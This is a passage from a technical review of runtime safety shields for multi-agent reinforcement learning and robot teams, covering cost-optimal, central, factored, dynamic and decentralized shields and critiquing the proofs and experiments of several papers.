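- The Boolean cost is 1 for any change, however many agents it affects.
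- The counting cost is the number of agents whose actions change.

Engineers can also give the agents different weights. Suppose drones A, B and C try to enter a row of shelves with room for only one drone, and A carries an urgent delivery. The weighted cost below assigns 5 to stopping A and 1 to stopping B or C.

| Correction | Boolean cost | Counting cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
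| Stop A and B | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Stop all three | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The Boolean cost is the same for all these corrections, so a shield that minimises it may stop all three drones. The counting cost rules this out, but only the weights favour A.

A small correction now may require more corrections later. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore add up the costs over a deviation period, which lasts until the shield next passes on a joint action unchanged. Suppose the shield can either delay one drone for two steps or redirect all three for one step. The delay costs 2 under both the Boolean and counting cost functions. Redirecting the drones has a Boolean cost of 1 and a counting cost of 3, so the two functions lead to different shields.

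A shield is locally optimal if no other shield has a lower worst-case cost per deviation period. This criterion does not account for mistakes after the period ends, so it suits agents that rarely make mistakes.

If the agents could make mistakes forever, a deviation period might never end and the worst-case cost might be infinite. The method therefore assumes that the agents produce at most b wrong joint outputs in a row. The algorithm has three steps:

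1. It solves the safety game and keeps every correction that is safe and necessary.
2. It adds a counter for consecutive mistakes, which runs up to b + 1.
3. It searches the remaining corrections for a strategy with the lowest worst-case cost, provided that the agents respect the bound.

If the agents exceed the bound, the corrections may cost more than planned. The corrections still prevent violations, because the last step selects only from those that the safety game permits.

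Bharadwaj and colleagues assume that mistakes are design errors, whereas k-stabilizing shields assume that an external fault has replaced a correct output. Engineers often develop agents separately, and each agent may pursue its own task correctly while neglecting a requirement on the whole team. In that case, there is no intended correct joint output for the shield to track.

### Treating the agents fairly

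A shield that minimises cost may always stop the same drone, which might then never complete its task. To define fairness, Bharadwaj and colleagues use minimal correcting sets. A set of agents is a minimal correcting set if changing the actions of all its agents can prevent the violation, but changing the actions of only some of them cannot. For two drones heading to the same charging station, {1} and {2} are both minimal correcting sets.

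A drone has an alternative at a step if some minimal correcting set contains it and another does not. The shield is fair if every drone that has an alternative infinitely often also keeps its action at infinitely many of these steps. At the charging station, a fair shield cannot always stop drone 1, because it could stop drone 2 instead.

This form of fairness is weak because it sets no limit on waiting times. A shield that stopped drone 1 in 999 conflicts out of every 1000 would still be fair. Fairness is also a liveness property. To synthesise a fair shield, the algorithm adds two bits per agent to each game state to record whether the agent had an alternative and whether the shield changed its action. It then solves a game with the requirement that, if an agent has an alternative infinitely often, the shield leaves that agent's action unchanged infinitely often.

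The experiments cover only locally optimal shields with weighted costs. In a small grid world, two agents share a charging station, and corrections to agent 1 are weighted more heavily. When both head for the station, the shield holds back agent 2. In the next step it moves agent 1 out, but agent 2 must wait one more step because no agent may enter right after the other has left.

The larger case study simulates three drones in a warehouse with two rows of shelves. Each row has 12 pick-up points, and each drone chooses among 17 prepared flight paths. The drones must keep their distance from each other and never run out of power away from the charger. They must also share the rows, the charging station and the drop-off point.

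| System | Bound b | Reachable game states | Time for the safety game | Time for cost optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3456 | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 59 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 59 minutes | 2 hours 44 minutes |

The bound does not affect the time needed to solve the safety game, because the counter is added only afterwards. Building the largest warehouse shield took about 3 hours and 40 minutes in total on a laptop processor. An engineer does this calculation once, before the drones fly, so several hours may be acceptable. For the warehouse, Bharadwaj and colleagues provide only these times and a video of the simulation as evidence. They do not count violations with and without the shield, or measure how much it slows deliveries.

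### A central shield for agents that learn

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extend shielding from single learners to teams. As with the water tank, they build a safety game from an environment abstraction and a specification automaton, but both automata now read joint actions. If a joint action leads out of the winning region, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action was changed receives a penalty.

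In their example, a blue and an orange robot stand in a row of six cells, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. The abstraction records only the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, so here d = −1. The nine joint actions have these results:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | d = −1 | d = −2 | d = −3 |
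| Blue stays | collision | d = −1 | d = −2 |
| Blue moves right | collision | collision | d = −1 |

The specification forbids d = 0, where both robots are in the same cell. Neighboring robots could still swap places if blue moved right and orange moved left, because d would go from −1 to 1 without reaching 0. The specification therefore also lists the forbidden joint actions for neighboring robots. It does not need to list any for robots with one free cell between them. If both moved into that cell, they would reach d = 0, so the game solver already blocks this joint action.

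Suppose blue stays and orange moves left. The shield changes orange's action to "stay" and gives orange a penalty of 1. It could also have sent orange to the right or moved blue to the left. Each of these corrections changes one action, so the number of changes does not determine which robot's action the shield must change.

A shield that minimises the number of changed actions can also make odd corrections. If blue moves right and orange moves left, stopping both robots would be the obvious correction, but it changes two actions, and stopping only one still causes a collision. The shield must therefore reverse one robot so that both move in the same direction, because no other single change prevents the collision. An engineer who preferred both robots to stop would need a different cost function.

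The distance is enough to describe the state only if every move succeeds. If blue stood against a wall in cell 1 and tried to move left, it would stay where it was, and orange would hit it by moving left from cell 2. To cover this case, the abstraction must also include the walls.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the central shield on four maps from earlier research, with two agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent considers the others only where it has detected conflicts. The table gives averages over ten runs, each evaluated for ten episodes after 1000 episodes of training.

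| Map | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Steps without shield | Steps with shield | Fewest possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 0 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 18 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10 |

The shield prevented all collisions, as its construction guarantees, and the agents also needed fewer steps on three of the four maps. The agents still explored at a rate of 5% during evaluation, so some of the collisions without a shield may have come from random moves rather than the learned policy.

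Larger penalties for collisions were not an adequate substitute for the shield. In a separate test with agents that learned independently, raising the penalty did not reliably prevent collisions, and the agents took longer to reach their targets. On two maps, they stopped pursuing their targets to avoid the risk of a collision.

Alshiekh and colleagues could show that if a single learner converges without a shield, it also converges with one. With several learners, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and most algorithms have no convergence guarantee even without a shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore rely on their experiments, in which training converged both with and without the shield.

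### Why the game grows so quickly

If one agent can be in m positions and has a actions, n agents have mⁿ joint positions and aⁿ joint actions. The safety game has to cover every combination of the two. For a map with 50 cells and five actions per agent, including combinations in which agents share a cell, the numbers are:

| Agents | Joint positions | Joint actions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
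| 1 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 2500 | 25 | 62,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 125 | 15.6 million |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 625 | 3.9 billion |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 9.8 million | 9.5 × 10²³ |

Each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations by 250. A computer that checked 100 million combinations per second would need 39 seconds to check them all for four agents, and about 300 million years for ten.

Practical tools avoid listing every combination. For example, the tool by Bloem and colleagues stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which represent a large set compactly if it has a regular structure. This can make considerably larger systems manageable, but growth is still exponential in the worst case.

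A coarser abstraction also helps less than the two-robot example suggests. In the row of six cells, two robots have 36 joint positions but only 11 distances. For n robots, shifting an arrangement left until some robot reaches cell 1 preserves the robots' relative positions, so the number of different relative positions equals the number of arrangements with at least one robot in cell 1, which is 6ⁿ − 5ⁿ.

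| Robots | Joint positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 11 |
| 3 | 216 | 91 |
| 4 | 1296 | 671 |
| 10 | 60 million | 51 million |

With two robots, the abstraction removes more than two thirds of the states, but with ten it removes only about a sixth.

In practice, the same difficulty appears with only a few agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues synthesised each of their shields within two minutes, but they could not build a central shield for more than two agents on any of the four maps. Bharadwaj and colleagues built one for three drones, but synthesis took hours. Both groups used the synthesis tool Slugs, but their games are too different to compare the results directly. For instance, the warehouse model limits each drone to 17 flight paths. Even so, three drones have 17³ = 4913 joint actions, and a fourth would raise this to 83,521.

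Könighofer describes two ways to keep such games small for Pac-Man. The shield can ignore ghosts that are too far away to matter, and it can treat the risks from different ghosts as independent, computing each risk separately and then combining the results. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divide the problem, using a separate shield for each block of the map. With these factored shields, they could protect four agents.

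## How can agents be shielded when they communicate only with those nearby?

The game for a central shield covers every combination of agents' positions, even when the agents are at opposite ends of a building and cannot collide for many steps. Each agent can instead carry a local shield that coordinates with nearby agents and ignores the rest. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) design such shields, which they call enforcers, in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multiagent Systems*. An enforcer runs on board its agent and computes a correction only when the agents' plans conflict, so nobody has to solve a large game in advance.

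### Communication groups and local safety properties

The environment is a graph, for example a grid whose cells are the vertices. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring vertex or waits. Two agents can exchange messages directly if the path between them has length at most d, the communication range. They can also communicate through a chain of other agents if each link has length at most d. An agent's communication group is all the agents it can reach, directly or through a chain, at the current step.

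Suppose d = 2, with a red robot in cell (2,5), a blue one in (2,7) and a green one in (4,7). Red and green are four cells apart, but blue is two cells from each, so all three belong to one group. Each agent in a group knows the next ℓ moves the others intend to make, where ℓ is the lookahead.

A safety property is local if enforcing it inside every communication group enforces it for the whole system. Raju and colleagues write this as

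φ(t) = φ₁(t) ∧ φ₂(t) ∧ … ∧ φₙ(t),

where φᵢ(t) is true if the agents in agent i's group are safe at step t. "No two robots are in the same cell" is a local property. "The doors at the two ends of the building are never both open" is not, because two robots in different groups could each open one door.

Raju and colleagues justify the restriction to local properties by stating that guaranteeing safety without global information is undecidable in general. This is a good reason not to look for an algorithm that handles every safety property on every architecture, but particular non-local properties may still be enforceable. For example, robots that share a clock can ensure without messages that two doors never open at the same time, by opening one only at even steps and the other only at odd steps. The method avoids undecidability because its designers fix one protocol in advance and prove results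 about it, not because the properties are local. No algorithm has to search for a strategy for each new specification.

### How far must messages reach?

The formula for φ refers to a single step, but a correction has to come one step earlier. Suppose d = 1 and two robots stand two cells apart, in cells 1 and 3 of a corridor. Each is alone in its group and detects no conflict, so both enter cell 2. They are now in the same group and φ is false, but they have already collided. With d = 2, they compare plans before they move, and one of them waits.

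Collision avoidance therefore fits the formula for every d, but the enforcers can guarantee it only if d is at least 2. More generally, two robots that each move one cell per step can reduce the distance between them by at most 2 per step, so they need a range of at least s + 1 to stay at least s cells apart. In one simulation by Raju and colleagues, the robots must keep a separation of two cells, so they need a range of at least 3.

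These numbers apply to robots that can stop at once. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) derives the range for vehicles that cannot, such as fixed-wing aircraft. Each vehicle commits to a trajectory that stays within a radius R of where it was planned and ends in a manoeuvre the vehicle can safely continue forever, such as flying in a circle. Vehicles must always stay at least δ apart.

Suppose vehicle 2 makes a new plan now, while vehicle 1 is following an older one. Vehicle 2 will stay within R of its current position. Vehicle 1 will stay within R of its old starting point, but it may already be R away from that point, so its remaining path can reach up to 2R from where it is now. The two paths can come too close only if the vehicles are currently less than R + 2R + δ apart. A range of

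3R + δ

is therefore enough for vehicle 2 to receive the plan of every vehicle it could hit. If both vehicles planned at the same moment, 2R + δ would be enough. For grid robots with R = 1 and δ = 1, this gives 3, and since robots exactly three cells apart cannot collide in one step, a range of 2 is enough, as in the corridor.

Vielmetti and colleagues also simulated a planner that avoids only the vehicles in range and does not limit its plans in this way. With eight vehicles, its safety rate was 75% at a range of 1, 87.5% at a range of 2 and 100% at a range of 10. At short range, vehicles often detected each other too late to manoeuvre safely.

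### Planning around agents with higher priority

Every agent with an enforcer has a priority. When the shared plans contain a conflict, the agent with the lowest priority replans first and sends its new path to the group. If a conflict remains, the next agent replans. The agent with the highest priority keeps its path.

To find a new path, the enforcer builds a graph whose vertices are pairs of a cell and a time step. Each edge leads from a cell at one step to a neighbouring cell at the next. If an agent with higher priority will occupy a cell at some step, the vertex for that cell and step has no outgoing edges, so no path can pass through it. The enforcer then searches for a path that reaches the agent's destination at most k steps late.

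In an example from Raju and colleagues, a green robot moves down a column and a blue robot moves left along a row. Both would be in cell (2,2) at step 2. Blue has the lower priority, so it takes a detour.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (2,4) | (2,3) | (2,2) | (2,1) | | |
| Blue, original plan | (4,2) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (1,2) | | |
| Blue, new path | (4,2) | (3,2) | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,3) | (1,2) |

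The robots in this example cannot wait. If blue could stand still for one step in (3,2), it would arrive at step 4 instead of step 5.

If no such path exists, the enforcer looks for any single move that keeps the system safe, and if there is none, it pushes other agents aside. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in cells 1, 2 and 3 of a corridor, and cell 4 is free. A has the highest priority and moves into cell 2. B's enforcer searches for the shortest path to a free cell, ignoring every robot except A. It finds the path through C's cell to cell 4, and B and C each move one cell along it.

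Raju and colleagues say that in their method each enforcer can modify only its own agent's behaviour. The fallback step doesn't fit this description, because B's enforcer determines C's next move. C may even have a higher priority than B and no conflict of its own. The agents could still implement the step if they all agreed beforehand to carry out such instructions, but C's safety would then depend on a calculation made on board B.

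### Taking turns

With fixed priorities, the lowest-priority agent might have to step aside forever. To let priorities change, each agent keeps a flag for every other agent. Agent a sets its flag for b to 1 when it reaches its destination after communicating with b. While b's flag for a is 0, b has the higher priority, because a has already had its turn. Once both flags are 1, the two agents reset them. If the flags are equal, a fixed initial order decides which agent has priority.

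In the example, the initial order gives green priority. Green arrives at step 3 and sets its flag, which gives blue the higher priority. Blue arrives at step 5, both flags return to 0, and green has priority again.

With three robots, these pairwise rules don't always produce a ranking. Suppose the initial order puts A below B and B below C. C communicates with A and reaches its destination while B is out of range, so C now ranks below A. When B joins the group, its flags are equal to those of both other robots, so the initial order still puts A below B and B below C. Every robot now ranks below another, but the proof that all agents make progress relies on one agent having the highest priority. The robots could agree on a ranking that respects the flags, such as C, A, B from lowest to highest, but they would have to compute it from all the flags in the group, whereas Raju and colleagues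 claim that the flags of two agents are enough to determine their order.

Rotating priorities are also common in multi-agent path finding, the problem of moving many agents to their destinations without collisions. The algorithm PIBT, short for "priority inheritance with backtracking", plans one step at a time. As *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) describes it, an agent in the way of a higher-priority agent inherits that agent's priority and tries to move aside, pushing others if necessary. If it cannot move, it reports this back, and the pushing agent tries another action. The agent with the highest priority reaches its destination within a bounded number of steps and then drops in priority, so that another agent becomes the highest.

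Pushing works only if the map has enough room. According to the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025), PIBT guarantees that every agent eventually reaches its destination only on certain graphs, such as biconnected ones, which stay connected if any one vertex is removed. Raju and colleagues assume that their graph stays connected if any one edge is removed, so every passage is part of a loop. A warehouse with dead-end aisles would violate this assumption, and a robot at the end of an aisle could not make way for another trying to enter.

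### Do the proofs support the claims?

Raju and colleagues claim that their enforcers are correct and complete, change a path only when necessary, and cause a bounded deviation. They also claim that the computation takes at most quadratic time in the number of agents.

The correctness proof relies on how the path-search graph is constructed, so it covers agents that find a path to their destination. The paper has no separate proof for the step in which agents push each other. The collision rule only forbids two robots from being in the same cell at the same time, so robots in neighbouring cells could swap places, which real robots cannot do without colliding. The central shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explicitly forbid such swaps. An enforcer could do the same by removing every edge that runs opposite to a higher-priority agent's move. The stricter rule that robots stay two cells apart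 also prevents swaps, because the robots are never in neighbouring cells.

The introduction promises that an agent's deviation is at most linear in the number of agents, but the main lemma gives a quadratic bound. An agent may have to wait until n − 1 others have reached their destinations. Each may need up to nℓ steps, because pushing can move an agent up to nℓ cells from its destination. The agent then needs up to nℓ steps itself, so the total is

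(n − 1)·nℓ + nℓ = n²ℓ.

With 50 agents and a lookahead of 10, this comes to 25,000 steps, whereas a bound of nℓ would be 500. The word "linear" may refer to the distance that pushing can cause, which is at most nℓ.

Completeness means that whenever a central shield can ensure safety with at most ℓ consecutive corrections, the enforcers can too. According to the proof, if a central shield can keep the agents safe, every lower-priority agent has a safe position to move to. However, a central shield may keep them safe by stopping the highest-priority agent, which the enforcers never do. The proof would have to show that the other agents can get out of that agent's way in time.

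The quadratic time bound assumes that the path-search graph has at most (k + ℓ)n vertices. One search then takes time linear in n, and all n agents may have to search. But the graph by definition contains every cell at every time step. On a 50×50 grid with ℓ = 10 and k = 5, that is 2500 cells at 16 time steps, or 40,000 vertices. The paper's results table lists 750 vertices and 750 edges for 50 agents. A graph with one edge per vertex on average would leave an agent almost no choice of path.

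Despite this objection, the quadratic bound can still hold in some cases, because an enforcer can leave out all cells that its agent cannot reach in time. On an open grid, at most 2r² + 2r + 1 cells are within r steps, which adds up to 2736 vertices over the 16 time steps, however large the map is. This works only while the agent is at most ℓ steps from its destination. If other agents have pushed it to the opposite corner of the grid, 98 steps away, the full graph has 2500 × 104 = 260,000 vertices. For agents far from their destinations, the search time therefore depends on the size of the map.

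### Fifty agents on one grid

Raju and colleagues measured how long the enforcers take on a 50×50 grid. In the best case, few agents are involved and the enforcers need only the computing time for one collision. In the worst case, all agents conflict and replan one after another.

| Agents | Best case (seconds) | Worst case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.29 | 25.8 |
| 30 | 1.62 | 48.6 |
| 40 | 1.64 | 65.6 |
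| 50 | 1.67 | 83.5 |
| 60 | 1.70 | 102 |

All these runs used ℓ = 10 and k = 5. Every worst-case time is exactly the best-case time multiplied by the number of agents, which suggests that the worst-case times were calculated rather than measured. The abstract's phrase "only a few seconds per agent" is accurate but leaves out the total. If robots move one cell per second and look ten steps ahead, they have ten seconds to resolve a conflict. In the worst case, 50 robots would have to stop and wait for more than a minute. The method's description also requires k to be at least ℓ and smaller than the communication range, but the experiments set the range equal to the lookahead ℓ, so no value of k can satisfy both conditions.

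According to the abstract, central synthesis is intractable beyond four agents on a 5×5 grid. The experiments include a central shield for only two agents on such a grid. For larger teams, the paper gives calculated sizes of the central game, which are larger than necessary. For three agents on a 3×3 grid with ℓ = 3, the table gives about 10⁸ states, which matches 9³ joint positions multiplied by 4⁹ joint plans of three moves per agent. A central shield can check each joint action as it arrives, so its game needs the 729 joint positions but not the plans.

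Central synthesis is infeasible for 50 agents, which have 2500⁵⁰ joint positions on a 50×50 grid, or about 10¹⁷⁰. The enforcers avoid searching this joint space by having each agent search only for its own path, treating the paths of higher-priority agents as fixed. The agents therefore don't consider all joint plans and may miss a better one.

### A shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced factored shields together with their central shield. Each factored shield belongs to a fixed region of the map and monitors the agents currently in it. An agent changes shields when it crosses a border. An engineer synthesises all the shields in advance.

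In the row of six cells from the previous section, one shield can guard cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. Blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. To move left, orange sends the right shield a request to leave and the left shield a request to join. Each shield checks the requests and actions in its own region and replaces unsafe ones. Orange may cross only if both shields approve, and otherwise it stays in cell 4. The left shield rejects the request to join if blue stays in cell 3.

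Each shield must allow for a refusal by the other. Suppose three robots all want to move one cell to the left: blue from cell 3, orange from cell 4 and green from cell 5. The left shield can accept orange because blue is leaving cell 3. But the right shield does not receive this decision, and green would hit orange if orange had to stay in cell 4. Green therefore has to wait one step, whereas a central shield would let all three robots move at once.

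The size of each game depends on the region and on the largest number of agents the shield can monitor at once. With a block of 3×3 cells and two agents, each agent is in one of the nine cells or outside, which gives 100 combinations. With four agents, there are 10,000. A larger map needs more shields, but each shield stays the same size. However, a shield designed for two agents has to keep a third out of its region.

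The property must also be one that each region's shield can check separately. A rule against two robots in one cell meets this requirement because every cell belongs to one region. A rule that robots stay two cells apart fails it, because robots in the neighbouring cells 3 and 4 have different shields. Overlapping regions could solve this, but the published method does not include them.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared factored and central shields on the four maps from the previous section, again with two agents. Each factored shield covered a block of 3×3 cells. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

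| Map | Steps, central | Steps, factored | Reward, central | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.0 | 7.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 12.1 | 13.2 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 28.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 14.0 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Agents with factored shields needed more steps on every map, which fits the delays at borders. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the learned policies as similar in quality, but on the MIT map the reward fell by almost half. A valid move lowers the reward by only one point, so the extra steps cannot explain this drop. Collisions with walls, penalized ten points each, may account for some of it.

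Factored shields also worked where central synthesis had failed. In two navigation tasks, four agents had to reach their targets while crossing each other's paths. They learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that trains neural networks for several agents together. Over 20,000 training episodes, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other without shields, and never with factored shields. In the task with more collisions, however, the shielded agents earned lower rewards than the unshielded ones.

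The engineers drew the regions by hand, using what they knew about each map. A border through a busy corridor would cause far more waiting than one through a quiet corner.

### Shields that merge and split

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach within the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and it splits again when they move apart. The algorithm also computes a new shield when an old one expires after k steps or when an agent is about to leave the states its shield covers.

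This removes the delay in the three-robot example because one merged shield receives all three actions. In grid worlds with four agents, both dynamic and factored shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps.

Xiao and colleagues solve a safety game that ends after k steps, which makes the calculation fast enough to run during operation. They prove that the agents stay safe at every step, but the proof assumes that a new shield always exists when the old one expires. This assumption can fail for the car from the previous section when its gap is 4 and its speed is 2. A shield that is about to expire allows speed 3 because the collision comes one step later, after the shield has expired. The next shield then has no safe action.

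Grid robots that can always wait don't have this problem, because every new shield can still let them stand still. In simulations with momentum, Xiao and colleagues gave the agents a strong brake. With known dynamics, teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions. In one of the two tasks, 12 agents that were penalized for collisions but not shielded averaged 38.2 collisions. A method based on control barrier functions, which are conditions on the state that limit each agent's control inputs, also prevented all collisions. Its reward with 12 agents was −138, compared with −129 for dynamic shields, a difference no larger than the reported spread of either result.

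In another experiment, the agents had to learn the dynamics from data and no longer had the brake. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90% for four and eight agents. This was better than without a shield, but far from the guarantee that normally justifies one. Because both conditions changed at once, the result doesn't show how many collisions came from errors in the learned model and how many from the missing brake. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that model errors can weaken the guarantee.

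Merging can also make a shield take as long to compute as a central one. On an open grid, a robot can reach 13 cells within two steps, so four robots in one group have up to 13⁴ = 28,561 joint positions, and twelve have up to about 2.3 × 10¹³. A central shield is computed before the agents start, but a dynamic shield has to be ready before the next step. Xiao and colleagues mention this worst case but don't analyse the running time. In motivating their work, they also slightly misreport the earlier experiments, in which central synthesis succeeded for two agents and failed only for more.

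### Always keeping a way to stop

Later methods fill the gap in the k-step proof by requiring every plan to end in a manoeuvre that is safe forever. In the method of Vielmetti and colleagues, a vehicle accepts a new plan only if it doesn't conflict with the committed plans of its neighbours, including their final manoeuvres. If it finds no such plan, it continues with the old one, which it can follow indefinitely without a collision.

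The simulations had up to 128 vehicles in an area of about 100 by 100 units, with a communication range of 16. Over five runs per scenario, no two vehicles came too close. All vehicles reached their destinations except in the scenario with 128, where 97% did and the rest blocked each other. In the scenario with 32 vehicles, each had 4.7 neighbours on average, and one replanning attempt took 1.4 milliseconds. The computing time depends on how densely the vehicles are packed, not on their total number. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that two vehicles in range of each other never replan at the same moment.

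*GAMBIT* (2026) adds the same safeguard to PIBT for robots that move continuously. PIBT originally checks only whether the robots' next moves collide, while the extended version also checks the paths along which they would stop afterwards. If the stopping paths don't conflict at the start, the algorithm always finds safe next moves with new stopping paths that don't conflict either, so the robots never collide.

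Other researchers use PIBT as a shield for learned path-finding policies. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) contrasts this with an older method, which picks one action from each agent's policy and stops one of the agents whenever two would collide. PIBT instead takes a ranked list of actions from each policy and searches for a combination without collisions, so an agent whose first choice is unsafe can still get its second choice rather than having to stop. Several studies have found that this substantially improves the learned policies.

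These shields prevent collisions, but they don't ensure the agents reach their destinations. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) gives the example of two agents that need to pass each other at a side cell. If one yields and the other moves, they pass. If both move, they collide, and if both wait, they are safe but stuck. When the shield proposes an arrangement of agents that has already occurred, the paper's method forbids one of the responsible actions and has the policy and the shield choose a different one. *PRIMAL3* (2026) recommends that shields keep priorities from one step to the next, which is also the purpose of the flags in the enforcers.

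Researchers have also begun to reduce how much the agents communicate. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) presents a protocol that lets agents leave the network while they don't need messages and is designed to keep the system safe despite these interruptions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds local shields for agents that exchange no messages.

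## Can each agent carry its own shield if all of them see the full state?

Agents that all see the full state can share one controller without exchanging messages, because each computes the same joint action. A shield is harder to share because it allows several actions in each state, and agents choosing at the same time may pick actions that are acceptable individually but unsafe together.

Safe local shields exist whenever a central shield does. But they usually have to block some joint actions that a central shield would allow, and someone has to decide in advance which ones.

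### Two robots at a doorway

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. This matches the earlier section's example of two robots at a narrow doorway if 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait".

A central shield reads both choices, so it can allow only (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A local shield gives its agent a mask, the set of actions the agent may take in the current state. Because the agents choose independently, their masks permit every combination of the allowed actions. If both robots' masks contain "enter", both may enter at once.

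The joint actions that a set of masks permits form an action rectangle,

R = R¹ × R² × … × Rⁿ,

where Rⁱ is a non-empty set of actions available to agent i. The local shields are safe if every joint action in the rectangle keeps the play inside the winning region.

A cautious engineer might allow an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do. This rule blocks action 1 for both robots, so neither ever enters. Two larger rectangles are also safe.

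| Rule | Mask of robot 1 | Mask of robot 2 | Permitted joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against every teammate action | {0} | {0} | (0,0) |
| Robot 1 has right of way | {0,1} | {0} | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Robot 2 has right of way | {0} | {0,1} | (0,0), (0,1) |

Suppose the team earns the most reward from (1,0). Only the masks that give robot 1 right of way permit it.

The larger rectangles require prior agreement, because both robots could enter if each used the mask that gives itself right of way. The robots don't need to exchange messages during operation, because the engineer can build the same rule into both shields. If the robots share a clock, the rule can also let them take turns.

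A central shield needs no such rule because every safety property has a single most permissive shield, which allows an action whenever any shield for that property does (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*). But the union of two rectangles may not be a rectangle. Together, {0,1}×{0} and {0}×{0,1} contain the three safe joint actions, but the smallest rectangle that contains all three also contains (1,1), which is unsafe.

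### How much freedom do rectangles cost?

The loss depends on how closely the agents' choices interact. If ten robots wait at the doorway and only one may enter, there are 11 safe joint actions, but no safe rectangle contains more than two of them. Two robots too far apart to collide lose nothing, because all their joint actions form a rectangle.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an extreme case in which an even number of agents must pick a given action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 of the 1024 joint actions are safe. But every safe rectangle contains only one joint action, because an agent free to choose between its two actions could make the number odd by itself. The cautious rule fails here because no agent has an action that is safe whatever its teammates choose.

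In principle, a team can accept these restrictions without losing any reward. Adalat and colleagues note that a finite cooperative game with full observability has an optimal policy that picks one joint action in each state. A single joint action is a rectangle, so some choice of rectangles permits that policy. But the engineer has to choose the rectangles before the agents have learned which joint actions are best.

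### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues start from a finished central shield and compute a rectangle for each of its states. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action. Each agent's mask initially contains only that agent's part of it.
2. It takes an agent and an action outside that agent's mask, and lists the joint actions that adding it would permit. These combine the new action with every action in the other agents' masks.
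3. It adds the action if all these joint actions are safe and the agents can still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise, it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every action of every agent.

At the doorway, the algorithm might start from (0,0) and consider robot 1 first. Adding "enter" to robot 1's mask would permit (1,0), which is safe, so the mask becomes {0,1}. Adding "enter" to robot 2's mask would then permit (0,1) and (1,1). The algorithm rejects this addition because (1,1) is unsafe, and the result is {0,1}×{0}. Considering robot 2 first would give {0}×{0,1}. The algorithm never stops at {0}×{0}, since it can always add "enter" to one robot's mask.

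The masks only grow, so an action that fails once would also fail later. This means the final rectangle cannot be enlarged, but a different starting point or order might have produced a larger one. Suppose agent 1 can choose a or b, and agent 2 can choose x, y or z. Action a is safe with all three, but b is safe only with x. If the algorithm starts from (a,x) and considers agent 1 first, it adds b and then rejects y and z. The resulting rectangle has two joint actions, while {a}×{x,y,z} has three.

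Yang and Yoshida avoid this by always choosing a rectangle with the most joint actions and breaking ties with a fixed rule. An agent with five actions has 31 non-empty sets of actions, so two such agents have 31² = 961 rectangles to compare. Four such agents have more than 900,000.

The first step of the algorithm by Melcer and colleagues also shows why local shields exist whenever a central shield does. The central shield always allows at least one joint action, so an engineer can fix one for each state and give each agent its part. Conversely, safe local shields together form a central shield, so they can exist only if a central shield does. Melcer and colleagues warn that synthesising local shields directly may be undecidable in some cases. Under their observation assumptions, however, deciding whether local shields exist is no harder than deciding whether a central shield exists, and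 the hard part is leaving the agents as much choice as possible.

### What every agent must observe

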